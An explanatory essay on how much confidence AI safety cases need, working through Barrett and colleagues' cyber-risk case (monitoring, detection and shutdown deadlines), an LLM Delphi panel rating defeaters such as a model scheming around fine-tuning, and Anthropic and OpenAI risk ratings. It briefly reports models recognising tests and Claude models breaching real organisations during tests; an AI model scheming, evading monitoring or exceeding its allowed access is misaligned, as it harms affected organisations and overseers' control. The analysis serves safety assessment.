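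Suppose an engineer's argument shows that the press fails to stop on one demand in 10,000, and the target is one in 1,000. If a faulty argument could mean a press that never stops, she needs 99.91% confidence. But if records of similar presses show that even poor ones fail on no more than one demand in 100, she needs only

(0.01 − 0.001) / (0.01 − 0.0001) = 0.909,

or about 91%. A mechanical brake that works independently of the controller could have a similar effect. It would reduce the harm from a mistake in the argument about the software, so the factory could accept a less certain argument.

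R can also stand for expected loss, which includes the severity of accidents. If R(not ok) is a million times R(ok), a one-in-a-million doubt doubles the risk. For catastrophic harms, the required confidence therefore depends heavily on R(not ok). This is also the hardest quantity to estimate, because it describes what happens when the assessors have misunderstood the system.

### A safety case for an AI system that lacks dangerous abilities

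Barrett and colleagues apply Assurance 2.0 to part of a cyberattack safety case based on a template by Goemans and colleagues. The case uses an inability argument, which is an argument that the AI system can't do the harm. (In a control argument, the system has the ability but safeguards prevent its use.) The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Its two subclaims are that the system wouldn't help attackers carry out conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

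Evaluators can test the first subclaim, but they can't test in advance for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so the argument for the second subclaim relies on responding in time. One claim is that a new kind of attack would not cause more than $1 billion of damage within seven days, because no past attack did so in the seven days after its detection. Another is that the developer would detect the attack and take the system offline within those seven days.

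The claim about the response has three subclaims. There is also a sideclaim that the activities follow one another without delay, so their durations of one, five and one days add up to seven.

| Subclaim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in its sideclaim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| The developer revises the safety case within five days of detection | 90% | 90% | 81% |
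| The AI system goes offline within one day of the top claim becoming false | 80% | 70% | 56% |

Multiplying the results for the three subclaims gives 21.8%. Barrett and colleagues report 0.2, using a formula that also includes the sideclaim about delays. The doubts in the three subclaims (52%, 19% and 44%) add up to 115%, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a confidence of zero.

Barrett and colleagues assumed these probabilities for illustration and describe the argument as hypothetical and incomplete, so the low results aren't findings about any real system. The calculation has seven inputs, three for the evidence and four for the sideclaims. The more general finding is that a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each input to reach 95% for this one fragment, under either rule. A whole safety case would need still higher figures, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could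 justify such figures for claims about future events.

### A panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues did elicit some probabilities, but only for defeaters and from a language model. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Their panel was 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned to 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The instances answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to instances whose answers had varied less between rounds.

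As a trial, the panel estimated the probabilities of 100 events with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its estimates were better calibrated than the site's forecasts. The panel then rated eight defeaters from the template. Seven received between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning, received 19%. Over ten runs, the standard deviation for each defeater was between 4 and 7 percentage points.

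Barrett and colleagues value the method because others can repeat it. But 50 instances of one model are likely to share the same blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the agreement of 50 independent experts. Giving more weight to steady answers doesn't help if those answers are wrong.

The wording of the defeaters is also a problem. The panel gave 71% to the defeater "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring". It is almost certain that they *may*, so the 71% presumably refers to a stronger claim, such as that they will outpace it within some period. The Metaculus questions had definite outcomes by a stated date, so good calibration on them doesn't show that the panel can estimate a probability for a statement this vague.

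### Is the product exact?

Barrett and colleagues treated the product as a simplification, noting that the same staff and budget might support monitoring, revision and shutdown, which would make the three subclaims dependent. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the step is a conditional chain, because the subclaims are worded so that 81% and 56% are conditional probabilities, and that multiplying these by 48% therefore gives an exact result.

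The 21.8% figure is exact for the claim that the developer meets all three deadlines. The parent claim is weaker because it requires only that the three steps take no more than seven days in total. If detection took two days and revision three, the developer would miss the first deadline but still have two days to take the system offline. The 21.8% is therefore a minimum for the parent claim, even before anyone considers the sideclaim about delays.

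The chain requires the probability of a prompt revision after a *prompt* detection. "Within five days of detection" includes attacks that the developer detected late, and a team that is slow to detect an attack may also be slow to revise the safety case, so the required probability could be higher than 81%. Since no assessor supplied the 81% figure, nobody can say which of the two probabilities it represents.

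### A subclaim at 48% in a sound argument

Bloomfield and Rushby answered Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples by saying that an argument must first pass a test of soundness, in which a subclaim with low confidence "would surely not have been adjudged true". Yet they recalculated this example without objecting to a subclaim with 48% confidence.

The 48% is a minimum, because the subclaim may be true even if the sideclaim is false. If the subclaim were always true in that case, its probability would be 68%, which is still far too low to accept it as true beyond credible doubt.

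The most likely explanation is that the argument never passed the test. Barrett and colleagues attach a defeater to the claim about detection, because attackers try to avoid notice and have sometimes exploited flaws for long periods undetected. They think this defeater probably holds. To continue with the example, they assume the only remaining doubt is a minor one about how quickly monitoring detects an attack. But the subclaim includes the limit "within one day", so doubt about speed is doubt about the claim itself. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, the assessment should have stopped there, with the top claim unsupported.

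Strong evidence can leave a claim more likely false than true, as in the medical test example. A real subclaim at 48% could also pass if assessors looked only at the weight of the evidence. A threshold for acceptance therefore has to include both a minimum probability and a minimum weight of evidence, and neither paper gives one.

The developer also could not easily accept the doubt about monitoring as a residual risk, because that requires an estimate of the possible harm. The argument relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee new kinds of attack, so nobody can say much about how harmful an undetected one would be. The same difficulty arises with R(not ok). Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers could instead argue that society or the affected systems would be resilient enough to withstand such attacks.

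### "Very low" and "low" alignment risk

Developers usually report their conclusions in words. With each new model, the AI company Anthropic publishes a system card that describes the tests and rates several kinds of risk. One is alignment risk, the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) compares that model's alignment risk with the "very low" risk of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic changed its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm to "low rather than very low". It also rated Claude Opus 5.5 "low" in September.

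These statements include no probabilities or ranges, so a reader can't tell whether "very low" means one in 1,000 or one in a million. That difference would matter greatly for a catastrophe. In a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low but not negligible", which rules out zero but sets no numerical upper limit.

A rating can also stay the same while the risk rises. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic likewise described the risk from that model as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". These comparisons show an increase that the rating alone would hide, but not how large it is or how close the risk is to "low".

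Some ratings depend on those of earlier models. For Opus 5, Anthropic reasoned that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying alignment properties. This reasoning sensibly avoids repeating work and supports the claim that Opus 5 is about as safe as Fable 5, but it adds little evidence that Fable 5 was safe. If the tests of Fable 5 missed a problem, similar tests of Opus 5 may miss it too, and both ratings would be wrong.

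*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related objection to the "very low" rating of another model. Anthropic wrote no new risk report for Opus 4.8, on the grounds that it was no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview. The paper argues that the reassurance sometimes goes further than the evidence, because the behavioural tests may not measure what they are meant to, the model may recognise that it is being tested, and some of the judges are AI models very similar to the one they assess. It doesn't conclude that Opus 4.8 is unsafe, but it questions the strength of the knowledge behind the rating, which the phrase "very low" doesn't express.

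The change to "low" shows that strength of knowledge can still affect the rating. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The company had disclosed in July that its models broke into real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

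Raising a risk rating because of uncertainty is consistent with the risk formula. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of a catastrophe is one in 10,000 if Anthropic's assessment is correct and one in 100 if it isn't. If confidence in the assessment falls from 99% to 90%, the overall risk rises from about 0.0002 to 0.0011, more than five times as much, although neither estimate has changed. A reader who sees only "low" can't tell whether confidence has fallen or the model has become more dangerous. Better tests might restore the earlier rating in the first case, but the second would require changes to the model or its safeguards. Anthropic's explanation suggests the first, so it is at least as informative as the rating.

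A change of wording may also correct an error without any change in the assessment. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected a rating in the summary of the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from "low" to "very low", to match a later section. Printing a range beside each rating would have made the error easier to notice.

### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI used a different kind of qualifier in August 2026, when it said that it "cannot rule out" that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level of cyber capability, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. "Critical" is a capability threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. The qualifier "cannot rule out" means that OpenAI had not shown that the model fell below this threshold.

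The phrase gives no probability and, much like "possible" in Kent's sense, would be equally true if OpenAI thought the chance was 2% or 90%. In safety case terms, the claim that Astra lacks a critical capability was unsupported.

That can still be enough for a decision. When a mistake could do great harm, a developer doesn't need to believe a model is dangerous before taking precautions. OpenAI, for example, paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. The same evidence would have been a poor basis for telling the public that the model had the capability.

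According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company classified Astra on 1 September as its first model at the critical level for cybersecurity. An inability argument could then no longer support the model's release, so OpenAI had to rely on controlling who could use the full capability. Any safety case would have to show how well those controls worked.
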